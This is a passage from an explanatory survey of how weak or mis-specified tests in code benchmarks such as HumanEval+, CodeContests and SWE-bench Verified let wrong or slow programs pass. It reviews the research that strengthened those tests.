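None of HumanEval's original tests exposed the error, so a correct program and a copy of the faulty reference would both have passed. If EvalPlus had added tests without correcting the reference, every correct program would have failed any test with a date like 12-31-1999.

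### What happened to the scores

Liu and colleagues tested 26 models, nearly all of which are now only of historical interest. The table shows the percentage of problems that each of six of them solved with one program per problem, generated by greedy decoding, which always selects the most likely next word or symbol.

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | Problems lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4 | 76.2 | 20 |
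| ChatGPT | 73.2 | 63.4 | 16 |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2 | 64.6 | 14 |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3 | 67.1 | 7 |
| CodeLlama (34B) | 51.8 | 42.7 | 15 |
| StarCoder | 34.1 | 29.3 | 8 |

The new tests cut GPT-4's solved problems from 145 to 125, a loss of about one in seven. That is close to the 12% loss in MBPP's much smaller adversarial study. When Liu and colleagues sampled many programs per problem, the largest relative reductions in score were 19.3% for pass@1, 24.9% for pass@10 and 28.9% for pass@100. For most of the models, though, the reduction shrank as k grew. ChatGPT lost 10% of its score on pass@1, 7% on pass@10 and 3% on pass@100. With more samples, a model is more likely to produce both a wrong program that passes the original tests and a correct one.

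The new tests also changed some rankings. With greedy decoding, WizardCoder tied with ChatGPT on the original tests and Phind was slightly behind, but both were ahead of ChatGPT on HumanEval+. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because WizardCoder's lead was only two problems and sampling gave different rankings. With sampling, ChatGPT beat WizardCoder on both HumanEval (69.4% to 61.6%) and HumanEval+ (62.5% to 54.5%), and Phind already led ChatGPT on the original tests. The choice between greedy decoding and sampling could therefore affect a close ranking as much as the choice of tests.

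EvalPlus later did the same for MBPP. According to *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), MBPP+ has 35 times as many tests as the original and omits some ill-formed problems. The EvalPlus leaderboard uses 399 hand-checked tasks from the 427 in MBPP's edited subset. Other copies of MBPP+ have fewer tasks, so scores from different copies may not be comparable. In an early EvalPlus leaderboard file, the added tests lower the November 2023 GPT-4 Turbo's score from 83.5% to 70.7% and Gemini Pro's from 72.9% to 57.9%. Google's hand editing had evidently left many weak test suites in place.

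### Sixteen tests did most of the work

In the experiment with smaller test suites, the choice of tests mattered more than the number. Liu and colleagues selected tests in several ways and measured how far each selection lowered GPT-4's original score of 88.4%.

| How they chose the tests | Average tests per problem | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|
| To cover the same branches of the reference solution | 11.3 | 86.0 |
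| To catch the same mutants of the reference solution | 11.4 | 82.9 |
| To catch the same wrong programs from other models | 13.8 | 78.7 |
| All three combined | 16.1 | 78.0 |
| Full HumanEval+ | 764.1 | 76.2 |

A smaller set of tests chosen to preserve branch coverage lowered GPT-4's score by only 2.4 points, compared with 12.2 for the full suite. Choosing tests that caught mutants worked better, and choosing tests that caught other models' mistakes worked best. The selection didn't use GPT-4's own programs, so its errors must have overlapped heavily with those of the other models. A benchmark author can't start with this method, though, because it requires a large set of tests to choose from and a supply of wrong programs.

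### The reference decides unclear cases

If a prompt doesn't specify what to do with an empty string but the contract allows one, EvalPlus uses the rewritten reference's output as the expected answer. Every generated test therefore depends on the reference author's reading of the prompt. A solution based on a different but reasonable reading can fail dozens of tests because of a single disagreement. The lower scores on HumanEval+ may reflect some false fails as well as newly exposed errors.

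Some failures on HumanEval come from misreading the prompt. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* is a 2025 paper on estimating confidence in generated programs. In its experiment with GPT-4o, incorrect programs for four HumanEval tasks received high confidence. The researchers inspected these programs by hand and traced all four errors to misunderstandings of the prompts, which more tests would not have clarified. After they added one clarifying sentence to each prompt, GPT-4o solved all four tasks.

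In *DevIntent*, Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026) deliberately created such disagreements by removing requirements from 49 HumanEval+ prompts while still testing for them. Problem 161, for instance, asks for a function that swaps the case of each letter in a string, but reverses the string if it contains no letters. The shortened prompt omitted the reversal, but a test still required "1234" to become "4321", and all five sampled programs failed it. Averaged over problems, 54.5% of the programs from Claude Sonnet 4.6 that passed the visible test failed at least one hidden test, as did 63.5% of those from GPT-4.1. Haing and colleagues count these failures as violations of what the developer intended, but the hidden tests are too strict for the shortened prompts.

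Property-based testing needs no reference solution. The tester writes a rule that every correct output must obey, such as "each item is at least as large as the one before it", and a program checks it on many generated inputs. *From Prompts to Properties* (2025) applied this method to code that StarCoder and CodeLlama wrote for HumanEval and MBPP, and found errors that pass@k had missed. But someone still has to interpret the prompt to write the rules. When Haeri and Ghelichi tried a property-based test generator on their own tasks, it caught 28 of 30 bugs but also enforced requirements that the specifications did not contain.

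### Inputs that the contracts discard

HumanEval+ and MBPP+ don't test what a program does with inputs that break a contract. This is often fair. One of HumanEval's prompts begins "Given a non-empty list of integers", so the programmer can assume that an empty list won't occur. A program that returns 0 for an empty list and one that raises an error both satisfy this prompt, so neither should score higher for how it handles that case.

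The omission matters when the program is supposed to reject bad input. A function in MBPP+ computes the area of a cone's curved surface from the radius and height, and its contract requires both to be positive. Without a check, a program given a radius of −1 and a height of 2 returns an area of about −7.0. The benchmark never tests whether a model's program would return this impossible answer.

In *ContractEval*, Lim, Hahn and colleagues (2025) built tests from these discarded inputs for 364 tasks in the two benchmarks. They used a constraint solver, a program that searches for values meeting a set of logical conditions, to find inputs that broke chosen parts of a contract while satisfying the rest. They kept an input only if the reference solution accepted it without the contract and rejected it with the contract. This excluded inputs that would crash the reference even without a contract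 check.

They then gave five open models three versions of each prompt. The table shows the ranges across models.

| Prompt | Pass@1 on valid inputs | Invalid inputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Original description | 75–82% | 0% |
| Description that states the contract | 71–75% | 23–41% |
| The same, with examples of invalid inputs | 70–73% | 49–53% |

The original descriptions often leave the contract unstated, so the zero in the first row does not mean that the models ignored an instruction. Lim and colleagues also count only Python's `AssertionError` as a rejection, so a program that raised another common error type, such as `ValueError`, may have counted as accepting the input.

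The second row is better evidence of a gap in the benchmarks' tests, because here the prompt does state the restrictions and the programs still accept most of the invalid inputs. In an example for MBPP's task 11, the description requires a non-empty string and a second string of length one. The model's program checked both lengths but not whether the inputs were strings. The usual tests would not detect the omission, so they leave the restriction unenforced. Part of the improvement in the third row may come from the examples showing which error to raise.

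Stating the contract also lowered pass@1 by 4 to 8 points. The ordinary MBPP+ and HumanEval+ scores would reflect this loss but not the added checks. The models tested had only about 12 to 14 billion parameters, so the rates are weak evidence about the strongest systems of 2026.

Haeri and Ghelichi's results suggest that missing checks remain a problem in stronger models. They evaluated three Claude models on 24 HumanEval problems, using EvalPlus's tests, and on eight tasks of their own whose short descriptions hid edge cases and invalid inputs.

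| Model | Correct on HumanEval+ sample | Correct on tasks with hidden edge cases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97% | 54% |

The second set of tasks is small, and its tests sometimes require behaviour that the description doesn't state, so some of these failures resemble false fails. Still, a high score on HumanEval+ evidently doesn't show that a model will anticipate bad input. The mistakes on HumanEval+ were mostly ordinary logic errors, such as a loop that stopped one number too soon.

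### Side effects, formats and speed

EvalPlus judges a program by the values it returns. Problem 88 asks for a sorted copy of a list, in ascending order if the first and last numbers have an odd sum and in descending order if the sum is even. It also tells the programmer not to change the original list. This function breaks that instruction:

```python
def sort_array(array):
    if array and (array[0] + array[-1]) % 2 == 0:
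        array.sort(reverse=True)
    else:
        array.sort()
    return array
```

Python's `sort` method rearranges the caller's list, which could damage data that another part of the program still needs. The function still returns the correct values, so it passes no matter how many inputs EvalPlus tries. The requirement to leave the list unchanged would be easy to enforce, unlike "use merge sort". A test could copy the list, call the function, and check that the original still matches the copy.

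Researchers who add instructions to HumanEval+ prompts can create new constraints that no test enforces. In *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) asked models to return their code inside JSON or XML. If a response didn't follow the format, their software tried several other ways to extract the code, then ran it through EvalPlus, so a pass doesn't show that the model followed the formatting instruction. They did this deliberately to separate formatting failures from programming failures, and recorded which extraction method worked.

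The original HumanEval allowed three seconds for all of a problem's tests together. EvalPlus gives each test four times as long as the reference solution takes, or 200 milliseconds if that is longer. This catches very slow programs on demanding inputs, but on most small inputs an inefficient method also finishes in time. A bubble sort, for example, sorts a list of twenty numbers in far less than 200 milliseconds.

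To measure speed, *Evaluating Language Models for Efficient Code Generation* (2024) introduced EvalPerf, which draws on all 563 tasks in HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Its generators make inputs exponentially larger until a run reaches a limit of 20 seconds or 16 gigabytes of memory. Filtering then removed tasks that still took too little computation to measure, including any that took about as much as printing "hello world". Only 121 tasks remained, so speed may not be worth testing for most of the problems in these benchmarks.

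Efficiency benchmarks can have weak tests too. *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (2026) examined 1,345 tasks, drawn from EvalPerf and three similar benchmarks, for which the original tests had shown no significant difference in speed. New tests revealed a difference in about a quarter of them. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) compared thirteen current models and found that the stronger ones wrote more maintainable and secure code, but not faster code, which indicates that efficiency is a separate ability.

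### HumanEval+ in 2026

HumanEval+ no longer separates the best models well. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each wrote three programs for each of the 24 problems in Haeri and Ghelichi's sample, and each got only two of the 72 wrong. Kadam says that the strongest models score near the benchmark's ceiling and that it is likely contaminated. EvalPlus leaves it to model providers to avoid contamination.

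Kadam's experiments offer some indirect evidence of contamination. For the two models that started with the highest scores, nearly every technique for improving code quality lowered HumanEval+ pass@1. One technique, which repeatedly revises code in response to an automatic analyser, lowered it by up to 9.94 points. On programming contests held after the models' training ended, none of the techniques changed correctness by more than the margin of error. One explanation is that the revisions disturbed solutions the models had memorised. But the contest results had the widest margins of error, so a small loss could have gone undetected.

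The best models fail so few problems that a few disputed prompts can decide their ranking. Each of HumanEval's 164 problems is worth 0.6 percentage points, so four misread prompts, the number found for GPT-4o, would lower a model's score by 2.4 points. Opus 4.8's total error rate in Haeri and Ghelichi's sample was 3%.

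## Programming-contest problems: time limits and input sizes that small tests do not enforce

Contest problems are usually more precise than HumanEval's prompts, which sometimes leave it unclear how a program should treat unusual input. An automatic judge has to give every competitor a consistent verdict, so contest problems state the size and range of the input, the exact format of the output, and limits on time and memory. Researchers have collected tens of thousands of these problems for benchmarks and training sets, but often couldn't get the judges' full tests. Some programs that were wrong or far too slow passed the small tests that were available.

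### What a contest prompt specifies

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) reproduces a problem called Backspace from the contest site Codeforces. The problem gives two strings, s and t, and asks whether someone typing s could end up with t by pressing Backspace in place of some of the letters. One input can hold up to 100,000 pairs of strings. Each string has between 1 and 100,000 lowercase letters, and all the strings together have at most 200,000. The program must print YES or NO for each pair, within two seconds and 256 megabytes of memory.

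These numbers rule out some otherwise correct methods. For a string of five letters, a program could try all 32 ways of replacing letters with Backspace. A string of 100 letters has 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, more than any computer could try.

### A correct program that is too slow

Suppose a prompt supplies up to 100,000 whole numbers, asks whether any number appears twice, and allows two seconds. This function compares the numbers pair by pair:

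```python
def has_repeat(a):
    for i in range(len(a)):
        for j in range(i):
            if a[i] == a[j]:
                return True
    return False
```

It always returns the right answer, but if all n numbers are different, it makes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. The table assumes 100 million comparisons a second, which overestimates Python's speed.

| Input | Comparisons | Time | Within the limit? |
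|---|---|---|---|
| 10 different numbers | 45 | under a millionth of a second | yes |
| 1,000 different numbers | 499,500 | 0.005 seconds | yes |
| 100,000 numbers, the first two equal | 1 | almost none | yes |
| 100,000 different numbers | 4,999,950,000 | 50 seconds | no |

Only the last input exposes the problem, and only if the judge enforces the time limit. The third input is just as long, but the function finds a repeat immediately and stops.

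A program that sorts the numbers first, or stores them in a set, would finish in time. The judge can enforce the time limit just by running the code, which would not work for a structural constraint.

Large random inputs may not be enough either. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding up the distances from every node of a tree to its root. A naive program walks the whole path from each node. In a random tree the paths are short, so even with 100,000 nodes the program takes only around a million steps. If the nodes form a single chain, it takes about five billion, so to expose the slow program the test writer has to think of including a chain.

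### Why the large tests were missing

Codeforces shows its tests after a contest, but according to Li and colleagues it cuts off any longer than about 400 characters. The numbers from 1 to 100,000, separated by spaces, take up nearly 600,000 characters, so anyone who copies the tests from the site loses the ones that enforce the size limits. Other sites publish no tests at all, and He and colleagues found that the human-written tests for most problems are proprietary.

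Li and colleagues at DeepMind faced this problem when they built AlphaCode, a system that writes contest programs. They made a dataset, CodeContests, to train and test it, and took the test problems only from Codeforces. To add tests, they made small random changes to existing inputs, much as EvalPlus later did for HumanEval. They kept a changed input only if 30 correct programs all gave the same output for it. They also dropped evaluation problems that had too few tests, and problems whose tests all had the same answer, since a program could pass the latter by always printing that answer.

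They then checked by hand how often passing programs were wrong. For each dataset, they picked 50 problems that a one-billion-parameter version of their model had solved and examined one passing program per problem. One of the datasets was APPS, a 2021 collection of 10,000 programming problems gathered from the web.

| Dataset | Tests per problem | Wrong | Correct but too slow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
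| APPS | 21.0 | 60% | 10% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% | not measured | – |
| CodeContests, before the changes | 12.4 | 62% | 26% | 88% |
| CodeContests, final version | 203.7 | 4% | 42% | 46% |

The added tests and the filtering nearly eliminated wrong answers but left many slow programs. AlphaCode's evaluation did apply the contests' time limits. But adding one to a number or swapping two letters leaves an input about as long as it was, so the timer had little to catch. (He and colleagues cite the 46% as the share of passing programs that were merely slow, but it includes the 4% that were wrong.)

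These figures are rough because each row covers only 50 programs. The 4% for CodeContests is two programs, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 14%. The rows also aren't strictly comparable, because the model had up to a million attempts at each CodeContests problem, 10,000 at each APPS problem and 200 at each HumanEval problem. More attempts make it more likely that a wrong program passes the tests, so the low rate for CodeContests is more impressive. DeepMind (2022) released the human markings for APPS and HumanEval, so other researchers can check them.

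AlphaCode's best model solved 34.2% of the CodeContests validation problems when it could submit ten programs for each. Cutting that figure by 46% would be wrong, because the manual check used a smaller model and looked at only one passing program per problem, and a problem with a slow passing program may also have a fast one. Li and colleagues got a more reliable result by submitting AlphaCode's programs to Codeforces, where the full tests applied. Across ten contests, AlphaCode ranked on average in the top 54.3% of participants.

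Some researchers still apply a time limit without large inputs. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (2026) runs each program on at most three public tests, with a five-second limit per test, and treats a timeout as a sign of an inefficient algorithm. But public tests are usually short examples, so most inefficient programs would finish in time.

### Generating large and valid tests

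*CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the tests in CodeContests with ones generated by programs that language models write, since a model can't practically print a graph with a million points but can write a short program that does. One model reads the problem, anticipates likely mistakes and writes a generator program, with about 20 commands that produce inputs of different sizes and shapes. A second model writes a validator, which checks each input against the limits in the prompt and reports any violation so that the first model can fix the generator. A known correct solution then supplies the expected outputs.

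The validators accepted only 67.1% of the 1.18 million tests that Li and colleagues generated. A correct program can fail an invalid test. For instance, if a prompt specifies that a graph contains no loops, a correct program may crash or never finish on a graph that has one.

Wang and colleagues compared the CodeContests and CodeContests+ tests on 1.72 million human submissions with known verdicts. For more than 4,000 of the 10,166 problems, the CodeContests tests rejected at least 90% of the wrong programs, but also at least 90% of the correct ones. Correct programs failed because some inputs were invalid and because the tests compared each output with a single stored answer, even though many problems accept several. CodeContests+ adds a checker program for each problem to decide whether an output is acceptable.

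The share of wrong programs that a test suite rejects means little without the share of correct programs it accepts. Wang and colleagues counted the problems on which both rates were high, for example at least 90%. CodeContests+ had over 80% more such problems than CodeContests when it averaged 25 tests per problem, about a quarter as many as CodeContests. With 98 tests per problem, it had nearly twice as many such problems as CodeContests.

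HardTests, a dataset by He and colleagues covering 26,600 problems, also uses generator programs, but adds a step aimed at specific mistakes. A model first describes several flawed solutions, such as a brute-force search, then writes generators for inputs that would make them fail or run out of time. The table shows what share of the programs that passed each set of tests were correct, averaged over four difficulty levels.

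| Tests | Programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Programs by GPT-4o | Programs by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 51.6% | 84.7% | 77.9% |
| TACO, whose inputs a model wrote directly | 61.0% | 87.8% | 81.5% |
| HardTests, directly written inputs only | 42.4% | 80.9% | 62.7% |
| The same, plus inputs from general generators | 64.7% | 91.2% | 76.8% |
| Full HardTests, with inputs aimed at flawed solutions | 79.2% | 93.2% | 79.1% |

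The generators made the most difference for the weakest model, partly because of time limits. Of the wrong programs from the three models in the study, 30.0% were too slow, compared with 14.9% of those written by people. On human programs, TACO's tests accepted a slightly smaller share of the wrong ones than HardTests did, but they also rejected 19% of the correct ones, compared with 7% for HardTests.

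These percentages also depend on how often each programmer is right. Suppose a test suite accepts every correct program and rejects 90% of wrong ones. If half of a model's programs are correct, about 91% of those that pass will be correct. If only 5% are correct, the figure falls to 34%. So with the same tests, wrong programs can make up a much larger share of a weak model's passes.

Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built *LiveCodeBench Pro* from problems that already had strong tests. The problems come from leading contests in which a coordinator and at least two expert testers try to break the judge's data until no known faulty or slow program passes. The full test set also had to be available after the contest, so that models would face the same tests as people. The benchmark had 584 problems by April 2025, a small fraction of the number in HardTests.

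### Attacking individual programs

General tests still miss many mistakes. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of wrong human submissions that four test suites rejected on 1,000 problems with a single correct output. CodeContests rejected 76%, HardTests 79%, TACO 84% and CodeContests+ 86%. TACO's lead over HardTests fits the results on human programs in the table above and is another sign that the ranking of test suites depends on who wrote the wrong programs.

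Shi and colleagues then had a model read individual programs that CodeContests+ had wrongly accepted and look for inputs that would make them fail. Adding these inputs raised the rejection rate to 96%, partly because they were designed to make wrong programs from the same collection fail. Better evidence comes from new programs written by models, where pass@1 fell by 1.7 to 3.5 points across five model configurations. DeepSeek V3.2, for example, fell from 83.3% to 81.6%.

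Slow programs remain harder to expose than incorrect ones. In *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025), tests written by GPT-4.1 exposed 42.0% of programs that gave wrong answers but only 20.9% of those that were too slow. Shi and colleagues also list time and memory faults as an open problem for their system.

### TC-Bench: choosing which wrong programs to test against

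A test suite's measured quality can depend on which wrong programs it is run against, so researchers need a principled way to choose them. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) built TC-Bench for this purpose in *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*. It scores test-generation methods by the share of known wrong programs that their tests reject. The programs are contest submissions, so they contain real mistakes, unlike mutants, whose faults are inserted deliberately.

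Using every available wrong submission would inflate the scores, because most of them share a few common mistakes. On a sample of 100 problems, one method rejected nearly all the available wrong submissions but only slightly more than half of those in TC-Bench.

Luo and colleagues start with a table of which official tests each wrong program fails, where 1 means a failure and 0 a pass. They give this small example:

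| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Program 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Program 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Program 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Programs 2 and 3 fail the same tests, so keeping both adds nothing. More generally, Luo and colleagues drop any row that is a weighted sum of rows they have kept. The number of rows left is the rank of the table, which is three here.

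The rank is also an upper limit on the number of tests needed to reject all the known wrong programs. The columns of a table have the same rank as its rows, so three columns are enough to produce all the others. Here columns 1, 2 and 4 will do, since column 3 is the sum of columns 1 and 2. A program with zeros in those three columns would also have a zero in column 3, so it would have passed every test and would not be in the table. Tests 1, 2 and 4 therefore reject every program listed. Fewer tests can be enough, and here tests 3 and 4 together reject every program.

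There are usually many ways to choose the rows. An algorithm called WrongSelect looks for a set of programs that fail different tests. It measures the overlap between two programs as the number of tests that both fail, divided by the number that at least one fails. Suppose program A fails only test 3, B fails tests 2 and 3, and C fails only test 2. The rank is two, so WrongSelect keeps two programs. It chooses A and C because their overlap is zero, while the other two pairs each have an overlap of 0.5. For larger tables, it starts with a random choice, swaps programs as long as the average overlap falls, and repeats the search from other starting points.

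Before this step, Luo and colleagues remove programs that fail more than 80% of the tests, since almost any suite would reject them. The final benchmark has 9,347 wrong programs for 877 problems, less than 2% of the original submissions.

In the TC-Bench experiments, the best method was He and colleagues' approach with Claude Sonnet 4, which rejected 63% of the wrong programs. When the same model wrote both inputs and expected outputs directly, without a correct program to run, its tests rejected only 24%. TC-Bench deliberately gives rare mistakes more weight, so the 63% doesn't mean that 37% of wrong programs would pass in ordinary use.

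The rank is also an imperfect count of distinct faults. Two programs might both fail because of integer overflow, but at slightly different input sizes. They would then fail different tests and could count as two patterns. More seriously, TC-Bench includes only submissions that the judge rejected for wrong answers, not those it rejected as too slow, so a test suite could get a perfect score without enforcing any time limit.

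### Mistakes that the official tests miss

Every wrong program in TC-Bench failed at least one official test. A program with a fault that none of those tests expose would show no failures and count as correct.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, found such a program among solutions to a 2026 problem from USACO, an American programming contest. The program, which had full marks on the official tests, solved the main problem, then grouped cows that had the same strategy and, for each group, ran a loop whose number of steps was the square of the group's size. Deng and colleagues' system, Arbiter, detected the loop and generated an input in which all 200,000 cows had the same strategy. The program then needed 40 billion steps and ran out of time. Another program with full marks used zero to mean "no limit recorded", although zero was also a valid limit, and it failed on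 an input of 14 bytes. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) also describes an incorrect program that passed a benchmark's tests but failed on a generated input.

Luo and colleagues found that some officially correct programs timed out on demanding but valid inputs, so those inputs looked invalid and were discarded. They therefore checked new tests only against fast correct programs, using eight for each problem.

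Deng and colleagues also tested Arbiter on 1,046 submissions to another contest site, the Universal Online Judge. Each had passed the site's standard tests, so a benchmark using those tests would have marked it correct, but another user later found an input that broke it. Arbiter broke 51% of the submissions, and GPT-5.5 broke 77%.

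## SWE-bench and SWE-bench Verified: tests written for one developer's fix

SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for work on whole software projects, collects developers' tests for their own bug fixes and uses them to judge every other solution to the same problem. People who set contest problems try to write tests that catch every wrong program, whereas a developer fixing a bug in a real project usually adds just a test or two to confirm that the fix works and to catch the bug if it returns.

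### How a bug report becomes a task

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) draws 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Users report bugs and request features there in posts called issues. A developer with a solution submits a pull request, a set of proposed changes that the project's maintainers may merge into the code. According to the survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), the SWE-bench team kept merged pull requests that were linked to an issue and changed the project's tests. The team then ran those tests to confirm that they failed before the solution was applied and passed afterwards.

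The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code as it was before the fix. It usually works as an agent, which means that it can search files, edit them and run commands over many steps. Its answer is a patch, a set of edits to the code. The developer's own patch, called the gold patch, is the reference solution. The model sees neither the gold patch nor the tests, which come in two groups:

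- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass on the developer's fix. They check whether the patch solves the problem.
- Pass-to-pass tests pass on both versions. They check that the patch hasn't broken something that already worked.

A task counts as resolved if the patch passes both groups. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks.

The fail-to-pass rule shows only that the tests fail on the old code and pass on one particular fix. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a test can meet this rule and still cover just one example of the problem, which lets wrong patches pass. A test can also depend on a name or message that only the developer's version uses, which makes other correct patches fail.

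The issues are also a problem, because people write them for colleagues who know the project and can ask questions. One issue from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, reports that a function accepts an option called `copy` but ignores it, and asks whether the writer has missed something. A programmer could reasonably respond by making the option work. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that this patch would fail because the project's developers had decided to retire the option. The test requires a warning in the exact words they chose while discussing the pull request, including the version in which support would end. The model never sees that discussion. In a later audit of SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, OpenAI blamed the same mismatch between issues and tests.

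### The 2024 filter

OpenAI worked with the SWE-bench team to remove tasks like this one. It recruited 93 developers with Python experience to review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers graded each task from 0 to 3 on whether the issue was too vague and on whether the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI used the most severe of the three grades for each question and discarded the task if either grade was 2 or 3, or if a reviewer reported another major problem.

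By this standard, 38.3% of the tasks had issue descriptions that were too vague, and 61.1% had tests that might reject valid solutions. The filter removed 68.3% of the tasks, leaving about 540. OpenAI selected 500 of these for SWE-bench Verified, including as many as possible that would need more than an hour's work and choosing the rest at random.

GPT-4o's best score was 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on Verified. Verified has a larger share of quick fixes, which explains part of the increase. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as we would expect if the filter removed impossible tasks at every level.

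Neither graded question was about tests that accept wrong patches. Reviewers could mention in a free-text field that the tests were easy to game, but they weren't asked to look for wrong solutions that would pass. The filter was designed to reduce false fails and did little about false passes.

### Patches that pass and are wrong

In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) manually compared the developers' fixes with 251 passing patches that SWE-agent produced using GPT-4 on the full benchmark. They attributed 78 of the passes (31%) to weak tests. Of these 78 patches, 32 were incorrect, 37 were incomplete and nine changed different files or functions from the developers' fix. For another 82 passing patches (33%), the issue or the comments beneath it contained the solution.

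Removing both groups cut the agent's reported score from 12.47% to 3.97%. (The paper also gives 5.49%, but only 3.97% matches the 91 remaining patches.) The drop exaggerates the effect of weak tests, because a patch copied from an issue can be correct, and because the starting score included 35 patches whose logs did not confirm that every test had passed. Subtracting only the 78 patches from the 251 leaves 173 of 2,294 tasks, or 7.5%. On Verified, Aleithan and colleagues judged 25 of the agent's 112 passing patches (22%) to be incorrect or incomplete.

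A reader comparing two patches can mistake an unusual solution for a wrong one. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, looked for evidence from running the code. They collected 877 patches with which three agents had passed tasks in Verified, and checked them in three stages:

1. They ran all of each project's tests. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developer's pull request changed, so a patch can break something that another file covers. Sixty-eight of the patches (7.8%) failed a test that the gold patch passed.
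2. They used differential testing to compare each patch with the gold patch. Their tool, PatchDiff, finds functions that the change affects, shows a language model both patches with the surrounding code, and asks for a test that one patch passes and the other fails. It runs each such test 20 times under each patch to screen out tests with unstable results. PatchDiff found a difference for 260 patches (29.6%).
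3. They picked 77 of those 260 patches and judged them by hand, using the issue, the tests and the project's code. They found 22 wrong and four correct, and could not decide about the other 51.

If the 77 are typical, about 74 of the 260 are wrong. Another 23 patches outside the 260 had failed in the first stage, bringing the total number of wrong patches to about 97, or 11% of all the passing patches. Wang and colleagues estimate that these wrong patches inflated the three agents' scores by 6.4 percentage points on average, although their abstract says 6.2.

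The estimate counts every undecided patch as correct. If all of them were wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%. The uncertainty comes mostly from vague issues. In one, the plotting library matplotlib crashed when saving a figure because the figure's canvas couldn't be stored. An agent's patch leaves the canvas empty when the figure is loaded again, while the developer's fix keeps it accessible. The issue doesn't specify which should happen.

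### An imaginary coordinate

One of the 22 wrong patches was for SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. SymPy normally simplifies expressions as it goes, but users can turn this off. An issue reported that with evaluation off, creating the ordinary point (1, 2) caused an error saying that imaginary coordinates weren't allowed. The error came from this check, shown here in simplified form:

```python
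for c in coords:
    if c.is_number and im(c):
        raise ValueError("imaginary coordinate")
```

The function `im` returns the imaginary part of a number. For a real number this is 0, which Python treats as false, so the check does nothing. With evaluation off, `im` returns an unevaluated expression, which Python treats as true whatever its value. The developer's fix replaced `im(c)` with `im(c).is_zero is False`, which is true only when SymPy can determine that the imaginary part is not zero.

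An agent called CodeStory left the faulty condition unchanged and wrapped the whole check in `if evaluate:`, so SymPy skips the check when evaluation is off.

The table shows what each version does. In SymPy, `I` is the square root of −1.

| Point | Evaluation | Old code | Developer's fix | CodeStory's patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | off | error (wrong) | creates the point | creates the point |
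| (I, 1) | on | error | error | error |
| (I, 1) | off | error | error | creates the point (wrong) |

The issue describes only the first row, and the patch fixes that. But the patch also accepts points that SymPy had always rejected. It passed because SWE-bench's tests didn't cover the third row. PatchDiff generated a test that covers it.

Half of the 22 wrong patches, like this one, solved the reported problem but broke something else. Six fixed only part of the problem, and three included a harmful, unrelated change. The other two had programming errors on lines that the tests never ran, such as a reference to an undefined error type.

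### How many wrong patches can better tests find?

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried to repair the benchmark by having GPT-4o write additional tests. They ran the gold patch and the agents' patches on these tests, and when the results differed, two of the researchers decided whether the original tests had been too weak. One task required a curve-fitting function in the charting library seaborn to handle missing data. The original test covered only the case where both x and y had missing values, so it accepted a patch that raised an error when only x did. The new tests exposed weak test suites in 26 Verified tasks and rejected 92 of the 584 patches that had passed the original tests for those tasks.

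Yu and colleagues also found patches marked as passing because of a fault in the scoring software, which more tests would not have fixed. SWE-bench works out which tests passed by searching the text they print, and it often misread the tests' names. In a task from the web framework Django, it mistook a description, "Regression for #9362", for the name of a test. Correcting how the software reads test names exposed another 79 wrongly accepted patches in Verified.

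*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a more aggressive system with the same lead author as UTBoost, was later applied to all 500 Verified tasks. GPT-5 first writes tests for code that is near the fix but that the existing tests never run. It then writes mutants, which are deliberately faulty patches that pass the existing tests, and adds tests to reject them. The faults are meant to resemble a programmer's misunderstanding.

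The researchers ran both systems' tests on the same 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading agents. Manual inspection showed that for 53 tasks, SWE-ABS had written tests tied to details of the gold patch. The researchers therefore reported results both with those tasks excluded and with those tests repaired.

| Added tests | Tasks in which a passing patch now fails | Patches rejected | Average fall in score |
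|---|---|---|---|
| UTBoost | 10 | 105 (1.0%) | 0.7 points |
| SWE-ABS, leaving out the 53 tasks | 206 | 1,683 (15.2%) | 11.2 points |
| SWE-ABS, with the 53 repaired | 251 | 2,184 (19.8%) | 14.6 points |

The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which took it from first place to fifth.

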